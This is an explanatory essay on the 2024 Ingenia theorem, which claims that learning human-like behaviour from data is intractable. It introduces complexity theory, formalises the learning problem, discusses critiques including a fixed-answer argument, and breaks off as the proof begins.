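# The 2024 proof that learning human-like behaviour from data is NP-hard

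## What does the 2024 proof claim, and what do its terms mean?

The Ingenia theorem is a result in computational complexity theory, the part of computer science that studies how much time and memory solving problems takes. It concerns a learner that must use examples of what people do in various situations to produce a program that behaves as people do. According to the theorem, no efficient method can produce such a program, even if the program only has to match human behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would. This applies to future methods as well as existing ones. Iris van Rooij and five co-authors published the theorem in 2024 and named it after Dr. Ingenia, a fictional engineer who tries to build a human-like AI under ideal conditions.

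In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that building human-like AI is "possible in principle but provably infeasible". They dispute the belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is both inevitable and near because machine learning keeps improving. By AGI they mean a system with human-level cognition across domains, and they use chess to illustrate that breadth. A chess program works on a fixed board with a few fixed rules, whereas a person can play the game, reason about why the opponent has just left the room in anger, and later draw on the episode when writing a novel.

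They conclude that any AI system engineers build in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, or even like one coherent capacity of a mind. They call systems that look human-like "decoys". In the second half of the paper, they turn to psychology and argue against makeism, their name for the view that researchers can explain cognition by building it.

### The authors and the paper's history

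The six authors come from different fields. Van Rooij is Professor of Computational Cognitive Science at Radboud University in Nijmegen, and her profile page there lists interests between psychology, philosophy and neighbouring subjects. Olivia Guest is a cognitive scientist at the same university. Federico Adolfi works at a neuroscience institute in Frankfurt and in psychology at Bristol. Ronald de Haan, of the University of Amsterdam's logic institute, and Antonina Kolokolova, a computer scientist at Memorial University of Newfoundland, are the complexity theorists. Patricia Rich is a philosopher at Bayreuth.

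*Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* was available as a preprint by 23 August 2023, when Bjarnason (2023) quoted its "astronomically unlikely" sentence in a short web note with the same title. The sentence remains in the final version, which the journal *Computational Brain & Behavior* published on 27 September 2024. Radboud University announced the paper in a press release, calling AGI "impossible". In November 2024 Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto posted a critique, objecting that the proof rests on an unjustified assumption about the data, and the same journal published it in 2026.

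Both sides of that dispute rely on a few ideas from complexity theory and learning theory, and most misreadings of the theorem come from getting one of these ideas slightly wrong.

### Problems, instances and running time

A computational problem is a general question with blanks in it, and an instance is the same question with the blanks filled in. One of the standard examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula's variables can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. The formula "(x or y) and not x" is an instance, and the answer is yes because the formula is true when x is false and y is true. For "x and not x", the answer is no.

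Trying every combination of true and false will, in principle, settle any instance of SAT. Two variables give four combinations, and n variables give 2ⁿ. The interesting question is how quickly the work grows.

The main distinction in complexity theory is between polynomial and exponential running time. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. It runs in exponential time if the number grows like 2ⁿ. On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, an input of length 60 takes under four millionths of a second with a method that needs n² steps, and about 36 years with one that needs 2ⁿ. At length 100, the first method takes a hundred-thousandth of a second and the second takes about 40 trillion years. Faster hardware barely helps the exponential method, since a machine a thousand times faster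 can handle inputs only about ten units longer in the same time.

The input's length is the number of symbols needed to write it down, so a short input can represent a very large number. Factoring a number by trial division means testing whether each smaller number divides it, and a number with just 60 binary digits can be larger than the age of the universe in seconds. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, by contrast, runs in polynomial time, because it needs at most about five divisions for each decimal digit of the smaller number.

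Van Rooij and colleagues call a problem tractable if some polynomial-time method solves it, and intractable otherwise. This convention is standard but rough. Mole (2025) points out in *Computational Complexity*, an encyclopedia entry for cognitive scientists, that the definition doesn't limit the exponent, so a method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps would also count as polynomial-time.

Theorists usually measure a method by its worst case, the instance of a given length on which it takes longest. They do this because any problem has some easy instances, and a computer can always look up a few answers worked out in advance. But the worst case may be much harder than a typical one. Mole's example is Tetris. Given a sequence of blocks, estimating how many lines a player could complete is hard in the worst case, even within any known margin of error. Theorists prove this by translating logic problems into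 block sequences that are hard by design, so the proof doesn't show how well a player can do with the random blocks of an actual game. The Ingenia theorem is also a worst-case result, in the sense that a learner counts as successful only if it copes with every source of data that the formal problem permits.

### P, NP and NP-hardness

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some method can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has evidence that a method can check in polynomial time, even if finding that evidence takes much longer. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a method that solves a problem in polynomial time can confirm a yes answer without the evidence.

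In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, a group that mathematicians call a clique. A computer can immediately check a list of 300 names by looking up all 44,850 pairs. But nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try.

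The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. It was still open when Fortnow wrote in December 2026. He and most of his colleagues believe the answer is no.

Reductions link the problems in NP by using a solver for one problem to solve another. Suppose Meta wants to find 300 users no two of whom are friends, the opposite of a clique. It can do this with a clique-finder by drawing a second network with the same users and linking two of them exactly when they are *not* friends in the first. A clique in the second network is a set of strangers in the first. The redrawing takes one step per pair of users, which is polynomial, so a fast clique-finder yields a fast stranger-finder. Therefore, if no fast stranger-finder can exist, no fast clique-finder can either.

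To show that a new problem is hard, one shows that a method for solving it would also solve an older problem already known to be hard. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that an efficient method for AI-by-Learning, their formal version of Dr. Ingenia's task, would give an efficient method for Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved hard in 2022.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently discovered that such problems exist, and Fortnow counts tens of thousands now known that all reduce to one another. Mole illustrates this with two puzzles. One is to decide whether a route can visit every station of a subway network exactly once, and the other is to decide whether three colours are enough to colour a map so that no neighbouring territories share one. A fast general method for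 either puzzle would give a fast method for every problem in NP, including the other puzzle. An NP-hard problem need not belong to NP. For example, the answer to AI-by-Learning must be a program rather than a yes or a no.

A proof of NP-hardness is a proof of relative difficulty. It shows that an efficient method for this problem would give us efficient methods for an enormous range of others, including many that people have failed for decades to solve quickly. The further claim that no efficient method exists rests on a conjecture.

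### Methods that toss coins

The Ingenia theorem relies on a conjecture slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, because the learning methods it covers use chance. A learner draws random samples, and an unlucky draw may produce a wrong result. Theorists therefore allow randomised algorithms with bounded error, which make random choices as they run and may answer wrongly, as long as the probability of a wrong answer stays below a fixed limit, such as one third, on every input.

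For example, suppose a spreadsheet has a billion entries, and it is guaranteed that either all of them are correct or at least half are wrong. Checking every entry would settle which, but checking 20 at random is almost as good: if at least half are wrong, the chance of seeing no error in 20 draws is at most one in a million. Even if an algorithm has a one-third chance of error, running it 101 times and taking the majority answer reduces that chance to well below one per cent.

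BPP (bounded-error probabilistic polynomial time) is the class of yes-or-no problems that algorithms of this kind solve in polynomial time. It includes all of P, since an algorithm can ignore its random bits. So if P equalled NP, every problem in NP would be in BPP. The assumption that some problem in NP lies outside BPP therefore implies P ≠ NP. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, describes both assumptions as widely believed but unproven.

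The claim that human-like AI is provably infeasible depends on an assumption. The reduction shows that if an efficient learner existed, there would be efficient randomised algorithms for every problem in NP. To conclude that no efficient learner exists, one must assume that there are no such algorithms. Few complexity theorists would object to that assumption, and the paper's critics have objected more strongly to other parts of the argument.

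### Learning a rule from labelled samples

In the simplest kind of machine learning, a learner sees inputs with their correct labels and has to find a rule that also labels new inputs correctly. Suppose the inputs are strings of three binary digits, the labels are 0 or 1, and the learner sees four samples: 101 with label 0, 011 with label 1, 110 with label 1, and 000 with label 0. The rules "copy the second digit" and "answer 1 if the first and third digits differ, and 0 otherwise" both fit all four samples. But for the input 010, the first rule gives 1 and the second gives 0, and the samples don't show which is correct. Of the 256 possible rules for three digits, 16 fit these samples.

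A learner can avoid this by collecting more samples or by favouring some rules over others. A common way to favour some rules is to limit their length, as van Rooij and colleagues do. This can greatly reduce the data needed. Suppose some program of at most 1,000 bits labels everything correctly. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs within that limit. A program that errs on more than a tenth of inputs has a probability below 0.9 of labelling each fresh sample correctly, so about 7,000 samples are enough to make it 99 per cent certain that every such program has failed at least once. Any program within the limit that still fits the data is then right on at least nine-tenths of inputs.

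Seven thousand samples is a modest number, but the learner still has to find a surviving program among up to 2¹⁰⁰¹ candidates. Trying them one by one would take far longer than the universe has existed. Sometimes the rules have a structure that allows a shortcut, and then learning is easy. The hardness in the Ingenia theorem is computational. Van Rooij and colleagues write that scaling up would require an astronomical number of samples as well as astronomical time, but with a modest limit on program size, only the time becomes astronomical.

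### Three claims that readers merge

Van Rooij and colleagues grant computationalism, the view that cognition is a form of computation. It follows that at least one program behaves as humans do, namely the one that produces human behaviour. They also grant that every candidate program runs quickly. In their account, the only difficulty is finding a program that behaves as humans do. This differs from the view that human cognition is not computation, so that no computer could ever have it. Alan Turing proved that no machine of the kind he defined can compute certain functions, and the physicist Roger Penrose, whom Guerzhoy discusses, has proposed that human thought also goes beyond what such machines can do.

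Dr. Ingenia receives a limit on the program's size and a way of sampling human behaviour, and the theorem concerns what a method can do with those two things. Dr. Ingenia may process the samples with any technique, from machine learning or elsewhere, but has no other information. A team that copied a brain's wiring cell by cell, or wrote a program from a correct theory of the mind, would start from other information, so the theorem has no bearing on its chances. The theorem therefore doesn't show that nobody can build AGI by any means, although the press release's "impossible" and some of the paper's own wording can suggest otherwise. The abstract describes *creating* systems with human-level cognition as "intrinsically computationally intractable", with no mention of learning.

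The theorem addresses the claim that no efficient method can learn AGI from data. Guerzhoy, who sorts doubts about language models by the kind of limit they invoke, places the paper among arguments that human-level performance is computable and tractable but unlearnable. (He defines this category by feasible amounts of data, whereas the theorem concerns computing time.) The word "efficient" is necessary because, given enough time, Dr. Ingenia could succeed by listing every program up to the size limit, testing each against the samples and keeping the best. This is the sense in which the authors call the task possible in principle.

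## How is learning human-like behaviour turned into a mathematical problem?

A proof about every possible learning method must define exactly what a method receives and what it must return. Words like "learn" and "human-like" are too vague for that, so van Rooij and colleagues replace them with bit strings, sets and probabilities. Their critic Guerzhoy considers this kind of exercise valuable even when the argument falls short of a proof, because it exposes implicit assumptions and clarifies what evidence would count for or against the claim.

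In AI-by-Learning, Dr. Ingenia must use observations of human behaviour to create a program that responds to new situations as a person might.

### Situations, behaviours and the source of the data

A situation, written s, is a string of n binary digits. The number n measures how complex the situations are, and theorists track how the computation the learner needs grows as n increases.

The string has to contain everything about the situation that affects what a person would do, so it can be long. A 3,000-character page of text takes 24,000 bits at eight bits per character, and may still leave out something important. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) cites an experiment by Francis and colleagues on the trolley problem, a moral dilemma about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. People who experienced the dilemma in virtual reality judged it very differently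 from people who read it as text. A string that recorded only the plot would be the same for both groups.

A behaviour b is a string of m bits, where m is fixed, and B is the set of all 2ᵐ possible behaviours. For each situation s, the set Bₛ contains the appropriate behaviours, meaning those that people might display in it. Bₛ always leaves out at least one behaviour, since otherwise no response could be wrong. The number of appropriate behaviours is also assumed to be the same in every situation, so the chance level is the same too. It is the probability that a behaviour picked at random is appropriate, |Bₛ|/|B|, where the bars stand for the number of members in a set.

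The samples come from the situation-behaviour distribution D, which gives the probability of each pair (s, b). The paper describes D as the product of one person's mind, or of the minds of a finite group of people. Dr. Ingenia doesn't see these probabilities and can only draw pairs, one after another.

The formal problem asks for "a way of sampling" from D, which limits the distributions the learner must handle. In the standard theory of learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, a learner must succeed on every distribution, even one from which no efficient procedure could draw examples. *Samplability makes learning easier* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) studies a less demanding standard from 1993, under which the learner only has to succeed on samplable distributions. As the title indicates, this restriction helps the learner. AI-by-Learning has the same restriction, which suits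 human behaviour because people produce it without astronomical delays.

### Programs and the language they are written in

An algorithm A is a procedure that takes a situation and returns a behaviour. Dr. Ingenia chooses a class of algorithms, such as neural networks, and writes them in a specification language. A program L is the text that describes A in this language, and |L| is its length. The size limit K is the maximum length allowed, which the authors suggest thinking of as the computer memory available for storing the program. Dr. Ingenia can buy more memory and try again with a larger K. The authors argue that anyone who expects machine learning to reach AGI implicitly assumes that the approach keeps working as K grows.

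The language must have some minimum power. It has to be able to express at least one of the following:

- feedforward neural networks, in which signals pass once from input to output;
- logical circuits, which combine bits through gates such as AND and OR;
- finite-state machines, which read a string one symbol at a time and remember only which of a limited number of states they are in.

The proof excludes weaker languages because nothing written in them could resemble human cognition. Such languages could also make the learner's job trivial. For example, if every program had to give the same answer in all situations, the learner would have only 2ᵐ answers to compare.

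They think a much stronger requirement would be justified, which is that the language can express any computation. They argue that people can in principle think infinitely many different thoughts and, with pen and paper, carry out any computation. They use the weaker requirement so that the theorem covers more languages.

The choice of language matters because the three classes can need very different amounts of space for the same rule. For example, a circuit can use 99 gates to check whether the second half of a 100-bit string repeats the first half. A finite-state machine needs more than a quadrillion states to do this, because it has to remember the entire first half. A rule that fits within K in one language may therefore be far too long in another.

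According to the theorem, AI-by-Learning is intractable even if every candidate algorithm runs in polynomial time, though the problem's definition doesn't require this. If the theorem didn't cover this case, one could object that the difficulty lay in running the programs rather than in learning, since testing a program that takes centuries to answer is slow no matter how the learner found it. The result also holds if van Rooij's 2008 "tractable cognition thesis", the thesis that all human cognitive computations are tractable, is true.

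### The formal statement

With these pieces in place, AI-by-Learning reads as follows.

> **Given:** an integer K and a way of sampling from a distribution D.
>
> **Task:** find a program L, with |L| ≤ K, for an algorithm A in the permitted class. With probability at least δ(n) over the randomness in the sampling, A must satisfy
>
> Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n),
>
> where s is a random situation of length n from D.
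>
> Both δ(n) and ε(n) can be any non-negligible function, meaning one that is at least 1/nᵈ, for some fixed power d, once n is large enough.

The symbol ∈ means "is a member of", so the expression on the left of the inequality is the probability that the program does something appropriate in a random situation. This probability must exceed the chance level by at least ε(n).

The other probability, δ(n), is the minimum probability with which Dr. Ingenia must get a good program. She may still draw an unlucky set of samples and end up with a useless one.

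Both requirements can be very lenient. If δ(n) and ε(n) are both 1/n², then for situations of 1,000 bits Dr. Ingenia needs to succeed only once in a million attempts, and the successful program needs to beat guessing by only one in a million. It is a separate question whether meeting such lenient requirements has much to do with being human-like. The function 1/2ⁿ, however, is negligible, because it eventually drops below 1/nᵈ for every fixed d. At n = 1,000, its decimal expansion has about 300 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit.

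### A toy instance

Suppose someone walking down a street meets another person coming the other way. Three bits describe the situation: whether the walker knows the other person, whether the other person has said hello, and whether the walker has time to spare. Two bits encode the walker's four possible behaviours: walk on (00), nod (01), say hello (10) and stop to chat (11). In this invented world, people speak when at least two of the three conditions hold, and otherwise they don't.

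| s | Knows them | Was greeted | Has time | Bₛ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | no | no | no | walk on, nod |
| 001 | no | no | yes | walk on, nod |
| 010 | no | yes | no | walk on, nod |
| 011 | no | yes | yes | say hello, chat |
| 100 | yes | no | no | walk on, nod |
| 101 | yes | no | yes | say hello, chat |
| 110 | yes | yes | no | say hello, chat |
| 111 | yes | yes | yes | say hello, chat |

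Two of the four behaviours are appropriate in each situation, so the chance level is one half. Suppose all eight situations are equally likely, the language is logical circuits, and K allows circuits of up to four gates.

Dr. Ingenia receives K and a stream of pairs, but never sees the table. The stream might begin (101, 11), (000, 00), (110, 11), (010, 00), (101, 10). The situation 101 appears twice with different behaviours because one person stopped to chat and another only said hello.

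One program she could return is "chat with people you know and walk past everyone else". It needs no gates, since it copies the first bit of the situation into both bits of the behaviour. Its answers are appropriate in all the sampled situations and in six of the eight situations in the full table. It goes wrong at 011, where the walker has time but ignores a friendly stranger, and at 100, where the walker is in a hurry but stops for an acquaintance who hasn't said hello.

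She could also return the circuit "(first AND second) OR (third AND (first OR second))", with its result copied into both output bits. This uses all four gates and is right every time.

Both programs would count as solutions. With δ and ε equal to 1/n², or 1/9 here, a program must be right with a probability of at least about 0.61. Being right in five of the eight situations is therefore enough. A program that always nods fails because it is right in only four.

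The toy example is easy mainly because it is so small. If Dr. Ingenia had room for a full table of answers, she could ignore the data and fill in the eight answers at random. She would get five or more right about 36 per cent of the time, and the problem requires success in only one run out of nine. Random guessing soon stops working as the situations get longer. With 20-bit situations, the table has about a million answers, and a random table reaches the required margin less than once in a million attempts, even though that margin is now only 1/400. This is why the definition of "non-negligible" refers to large n, and why no single small example can show whether the problem is hard.

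### Five idealisations

The authors describe Dr. Ingenia's circumstances as far better than those of any real engineer. They list five advantages:

- (a) She can sample at random and without bias. Real developers train largely on text and images from the internet, often stripped of their context.
- (b) Her data contain no noise, errors or irrelevant detail. Real developers often don't know who produced a piece of data, exactly what situation prompted it, or where one behaviour ends and the next begins.
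- (c) She can use any method, present or future.
- (d) She needs to succeed only with a small probability, and her program needs to match human behaviour only slightly better than chance. A company that wants human-level AI needs a much closer match.
- (e) She has a guarantee that a suitable algorithm exists. Real developers have no such guarantee, since computationalism might be false.

"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" argues that if the task is intractable even under these conditions, the real task must be at least as hard. It calls the result a "reliable *lower*-bound" on the difficulty of building human-like AI from human data.

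Some of these advantages are substantial. Clean data, for example, can make a very hard problem easy. Suppose a rule looks at certain hidden positions in a string and outputs 1 if they contain an odd number of ones. With clean samples, a learner can find the positions quickly by solving a system of linear equations. If a tenth of the labels are wrong at random, the task becomes so hard that cryptographers have built encryption schemes that rely on its difficulty.

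Freedom of method (c) widens the range of learners that the theorem covers, but doesn't change the task. The guarantee (e) follows from computationalism only when K is large enough to hold a suitable program, and the formal statement doesn't require K to be that large. If every program that beats chance by the required margin is longer than K, Dr. Ingenia has no suitable program to find.

### What the model leaves out

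Each sample consists of one situation and one behaviour, and nothing carries over to the next sample. But what people say in a conversation depends on what came before. To represent this in the model, one puts the whole history into s, much as a chatbot receives the transcript so far each time it replies. This loses no information, but it makes n very large. Forty turns of a hundred words each come to roughly 190,000 bits, so Dr. Ingenia will almost never see the same situation twice.

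A more serious omission is that Dr. Ingenia can only observe. In the paper's summary of the idealisations, she can sample randomly "if they so wish", which suggests that she has other options, but the formal problem gives her none. She can't choose a situation and ask what a person would do in it, or run an experiment to separate two explanations that fit her data. In the toy instance, she could find out whether to prefer the four-gate circuit by asking one question about 011, but as a passive learner she has to wait for that situation to come up.

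With eight situations the wait is short, but in general, being able to ask questions can make a hard problem easy. Dana Angluin proved in 1987 that a learner can identify any finite-state machine in polynomial time if it can ask about strings of its choice and receives a counterexample whenever its guess is wrong. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant later showed that learning such machines from random examples alone is as hard as breaking well-known cryptographic systems. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, some small circuits remain unlearnable even for a learner who can ask about any input, so letting Dr. Ingenia ask questions wouldn't necessarily make her problem tractable.

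She also gets no feedback on her own attempts. Suppose her program stops to chat in situation 101 and the next sample shows a person saying hello there. Both are appropriate, but she can't tell that from the mismatch. In the toy instance, if people choose evenly between the two appropriate behaviours, a perfect program agrees with fresh samples only half the time. A human judge could tell her that the program's behaviour was appropriate. Children get this kind of feedback constantly, and chatbot developers pay people to provide it.

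Finally, a sample need not show how a person got from the situation to the behaviour. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) points out that people often need pen and paper to carry out an algorithm, and that learning may become easier if the data include the intermediate steps. The model can treat each line of working as a separate behaviour, but the formal statement does not require D to contain such lines.

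These omissions matter for the claim of a lower bound because they make Dr. Ingenia's task harder in some respects than a real engineer's. Guerzhoy disputes the bound for a related reason. He argues that the paper simplifies the problem in some ways without proving that it doesn't make the problem harder in others. His main example is the distribution D, which the formal statement doesn't require to come from humans.

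## What counts as human-like in the proof?

Dr. Ingenia's program formally counts as human-like if it behaves appropriately in a random situation with probability at least |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n), which is the chance level plus a margin.

The formula only makes sense if Bₛ has the same size in every situation, since otherwise the chance level would change with s. In real life the sizes differ a lot. "What is seven times eight?" has a handful of acceptable answers, while "What did you do at the weekend?" has thousands. Van Rooij and colleagues call equal sizes a simplifying assumption, and it is harmless because the average size of Bₛ would also work. For example, if half of all situations allow one behaviour out of four and the other half allow three, the chance level is one half.

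### Why the authors set the bar so low

The paper calls this an "extremely low bar" and sets it low deliberately, to get a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. A lower bar lets the theorem rule out more methods. Suppose a company wants a program that does something appropriate in 99 situations out of 100. A method that found such programs would also solve the easier problem of doing slightly better than guessing, since those programs already do. So if no efficient method can solve the easier problem, none can give the company what it wants.

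This reasoning holds only if meeting the stricter standard guarantees meeting the lower one, and both standards apply to the same sources of data.

The margin ε(n) has to be non-negligible because someone has to be able to detect it. When the chance level is one half, it takes roughly 1/ε² test situations to distinguish a program with a margin of ε from random guessing. A margin of 0.01 therefore takes about 10,000 tests to detect. If the margin shrinks polynomially in n, the number of tests grows polynomially, and testing stays tractable. The table compares a margin of 1/n² with a negligible one, 1/2^√n.

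| n | Edge of 1/n² | Tests needed | Edge of 1/2^√n | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10⁸ | 1 in 1,024 | 10⁶ |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 10¹² | 1 in 3 billion | 10¹⁹ |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 10¹⁶ | 1 in 10³⁰ | 10⁶⁰ |

At n = 100 the negligible edge is actually the bigger of the two, but it soon falls far behind.

A non-negligible margin can also be large, such as a constant 0.4. The theorem covers every non-negligible margin, so it still applies if an engineer insists on beating chance by 40 percentage points.

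### What membership in Bₛ leaves out

A behaviour is either in Bₛ or not, however often people display it. Take a question to which people say yes 99 times in 100 and no once. They could also laugh or walk away, but nobody ever does. Bₛ then contains two of the four possible behaviours, yes and no, so the chance level is one half. A program that always says no scores 100 per cent, even though people rarely say no.

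One could try to repair this by counting a behaviour as human-like only if at least, say, 5 per cent of people display it. The formal statement has no such threshold, and adding one would violate another idealisation, that Dr. Ingenia's data are clean, because one sample in a hundred would now contain a "no" that the definition treats as a mistake.

The criterion also averages over situations, so a very narrow program can meet it. The paper's own example of a system without human breadth is a chess program. If one human situation in a million is a chess position, and the program makes sensible moves there but outputs gibberish everywhere else, it scores one in a million. If a random guess is almost never appropriate, the program needs to score little more than ε(n). For situations of 24,000 bits, about a page of text, an ε(n) of 1/n² is one in 576 million. The chess program's score is several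 hundred times higher, so it counts as human-like under the formal criterion.

Finally, the criterion covers only outputs. The paper points out, in its discussion of psychological theories, that different sorting algorithms can solve the same sorting problem. Two such programs would get the same score under this criterion, even if only one of them worked the way a person does. The lower bound still holds, because a program that reproduced human cognition would also reproduce human behaviour, so reproducing the cognition is at least as hard.

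### Stricter standards

Human-likeness could be defined more strictly in several ways. One is to measure how often the program does what a randomly chosen person does in the same situation. Another is to require the program to match the frequencies of human behaviour, so that if people say no once in a hundred times, the program does too.

A third approach is to use a judge. Mitropolsky (2026), in a post on the Poggio Lab's blog at MIT, describes a Turing test in which people interact with either a human or a machine, chosen at random, and the machine passes if they do no better than chance at telling which it is. This differs from AI-by-Learning, where the machine itself has to do better than chance. Guerzhoy suggests an expanded version for language, in which the machine's output has to pass for human in any context, including live conversation, and experts may check its knowledge and reasoning.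 He adds that not every sceptic would accept even this, and that "human-level" is inherently hard to formalise.

The table gives three programs' scores on the yes-or-no question to show how much these standards differ. The judge knows how often people say yes, uses the best possible strategy, and sees either one answer or a hundred independent ones.

| | Always yes | Always no | Yes 99%, no 1%, at random |
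|---|---|---|---|
| Output is in Bₛ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Agrees with a random person | 99% | 1% | 98% |
| Judge is right after one answer | 50.5% | 99.5% | 50% |
| Judge is right after 100 answers | 82% | almost 100% | 50% |

The formal criterion doesn't distinguish between the three programs. Measuring agreement with people rules out the program that always says no, but it ranks "always yes" slightly above the program that behaves exactly as people do, because people agree with one another only 98 per cent of the time. The judge needs many answers to detect "always yes". A hundred people would all say yes only about 37 per cent of the time, so a hundred yeses in a row is suspicious but not conclusive. Only the program that says yes and no as often as people do remains undetectable however many answers the judge sees.

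Meeting any of these standards well enough guarantees clearing the low bar, provided that the judge in a Turing test can recognise inappropriate behaviour. Everything people do in a situation belongs to Bₛ, so a program that agrees with them 60 per cent of the time behaves appropriately at least 60 per cent of the time. In the Turing test, suppose the judge says "machine" whenever the behaviour falls outside Bₛ and "human" otherwise. If the program behaves inappropriately with probability p, the judge is right with probability 1/2 + p/2, so a program that keeps the judge at chance must behave appropriately almost always. A judge who can't recognise inappropriate behaviour might pass a program that fails the formal criterion.

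Some theorists have used similarly demanding standards. *Universal AI as Imitation* measures success by how far an agent's actions diverge from those its target would have taken in its place. It proves that the total divergence stays finite, so the agent makes only finitely many large deviations, and that the agent can learn to behave like any computable function. The theory builds on Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that weighs every possible program and that no computer can fully carry out. Very faithful imitation is therefore possible in theory with unlimited computing time, which fits van Rooij and colleagues' claim that AGI is possible in principle.

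### A fixed answer on human data

The program that always says no gets its perfect score on a single question. A program that gives a fixed answer can also count as human-like across human behaviour as a whole, which matters more for interpreting the theorem.

If a behaviour is a string of 80 bits, it can hold 13 characters at six bits each, enough for "I don't know". There are 2⁸⁰ such strings, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, and nearly all of them are gibberish. If 1,000 strings are appropriate in each situation, the chance level is about 8 in 10²². A program that answers "I don't know" to everything scores 0.05 if that answer fits 5 per cent of situations. If the required margin over chance is ε(n) = 1/n², the program meets it for every n from five upwards.

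The 5 per cent is a guess, but its accuracy hardly matters. For situations of 24,000 bits, the program passes if its answer fits slightly more than one situation in 576 million, so it would still pass if the guess were too high by a factor of 28 million.

Dr. Ingenia can also find the answer without thinking of it herself, by drawing a large batch of samples, counting the behaviours and returning the most common one. Every sampled behaviour is appropriate in the situation it came from, so if "I don't know" makes up 1 per cent of what people do, it is appropriate in at least 1 per cent of situations. With a few thousand samples, she will find it or something more common.

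For each behaviour b, let p(b) be the share of situations in which b is appropriate. The sum of p(b) over all behaviours is the average size of Bₛ, so the average of p(b) is |Bₛ|/|B|, which is the chance level. At least one fixed answer must therefore do as well as chance. Every fixed answer fails exactly when no behaviour's p(b) exceeds chance by at least ε(n).

The street encounter used earlier as a toy instance has this property. Each of its four behaviours fits exactly four of the eight situations, which is why always nodding failed. But if the situations in which people don't speak made up two-thirds of encounters, always nodding would score 0.67, above the bar of about 0.61. Ordinary human behaviour, written as 80-bit strings, is far from balanced, because most strings fit no situation, while "yes", "thanks" and saying nothing fit many.

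This creates a dilemma. If D has to be real human behaviour, then on any plausible estimate a trivial program meets the standard and simple counting finds it. The problem is then easy, but this doesn't show whether it would be easy under stricter standards. If D can be any source, the problem is hard, but only because of sources for which no fixed answer helps. In the proof's two-label problem, for instance, the difficult case is one in which no small program, including "always 1", does noticeably better than a coin flip.

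The dilemma follows from the definition alone, but the paper's critics haven't pressed it. Guerzhoy demands a precise definition of "human-like", but his published critique concentrates on the choice of D and doesn't mention fixed answers. The closest objection comes from a user called Dylan16807 in a 2024 Hacker News thread about the press release. He grants that the paper's bounds are generous in many ways, but objects that the learner has to succeed on *any* set of behaviours. His example is a data set that sorts integers into two groups according to what they look like after encryption with a secret key. If the groups are equally large, a fixed answer is right half the time, as often as a guess. The low bar is hard to clear on this kind of data, which doesn't much resemble a record of human life.

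In the same thread, van Rooij summarised the paper as showing that no tractable method can produce AGI "by training on human data". The paper goes further, saying that existing systems "fail to meet the low standard set in the Ingenia Theorem". Taken literally, this claim is almost certainly wrong, because a program that only ever says "I don't know" meets the standard on human data. How closely existing systems resemble people under serious testing is a separate, empirical question.

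The paper's related remark that AI systems will be "wrong in exponentially many situations" is also compatible with very good performance. There are about 10³⁰¹ situations of 1,000 bits, so a program that is wrong in one in a million of them is wrong in about 10²⁹⁵.

### What the authors could reply

One possible reply is that clearing the bar is necessary for a program to be human-like but not sufficient, and silly programs are bound to meet some necessary conditions. Another is that a method that always returns "I don't know" doesn't solve AI-by-Learning, because it fails on other sources that the problem permits. Both points are correct, and the theorem still holds mathematically. But they defend the result about arbitrary sources, and the dilemma concerns human ones.

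A better reply is to require a program that is right in 90 per cent of situations. The theorem holds for every non-negligible margin, so it would still hold under this requirement, while "I don't know" and the chess program would both fail on human data. Another option is to keep the small margin but measure it from the score of the best fixed answer instead of from chance. The theorem still holds after this change too. In the proof's hard case, no fixed answer does noticeably better than chance, so changing the baseline makes no real difference. In the other case, a perfect program exists, and either a fixed answer already does noticeably better than chance or the learner has to find a program that does.

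Moving the baseline doesn't help much with human data, however. Suppose a program says "hello" when someone greets it and "I don't know" the rest of the time. If greetings make up 1 per cent of situations and "I don't know" is the wrong response to them, the program beats "I don't know" alone by one percentage point, which is far more than 1/n² for a page of text. The program therefore passes if "I don't know" is the best fixed answer. Raising the baseline again could exclude two-answer programs, but a program with three answers could then pass in the same way.

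The 90 per cent standard avoids this regress and comes much closer to what people mean by human-like, but adopting it means giving up the claim that even the slightest resemblance to human behaviour is out of reach. No trivial program refutes the claim that the 90 per cent standard is hard to meet, and the fixed-answer argument gives no reason to think that meeting it is easy. But the theorem doesn't show that meeting it is hard for human data, unless human behaviour is among the sources that are hard to learn.

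## How does the proof work, step by step?

The proof is by contradiction. Van Rooij and colleagues suppose that an efficient learner for AI-by-Learning exists and build it into a procedure that would efficiently solve Perfect-vs-Chance, which Hirahara had already proved hard.

The opposite construction, using a solver for Perfect-vs-Chance to learn human behaviour, would show only that AI-by-Learning is no harder than Perfect-vs-Chance. That is also true of every easy problem, so it would not prove that AI-by-Learning is hard.

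### Perfect-vs-Chance

Perfect-vs-Chance concerns a source that produces strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1.

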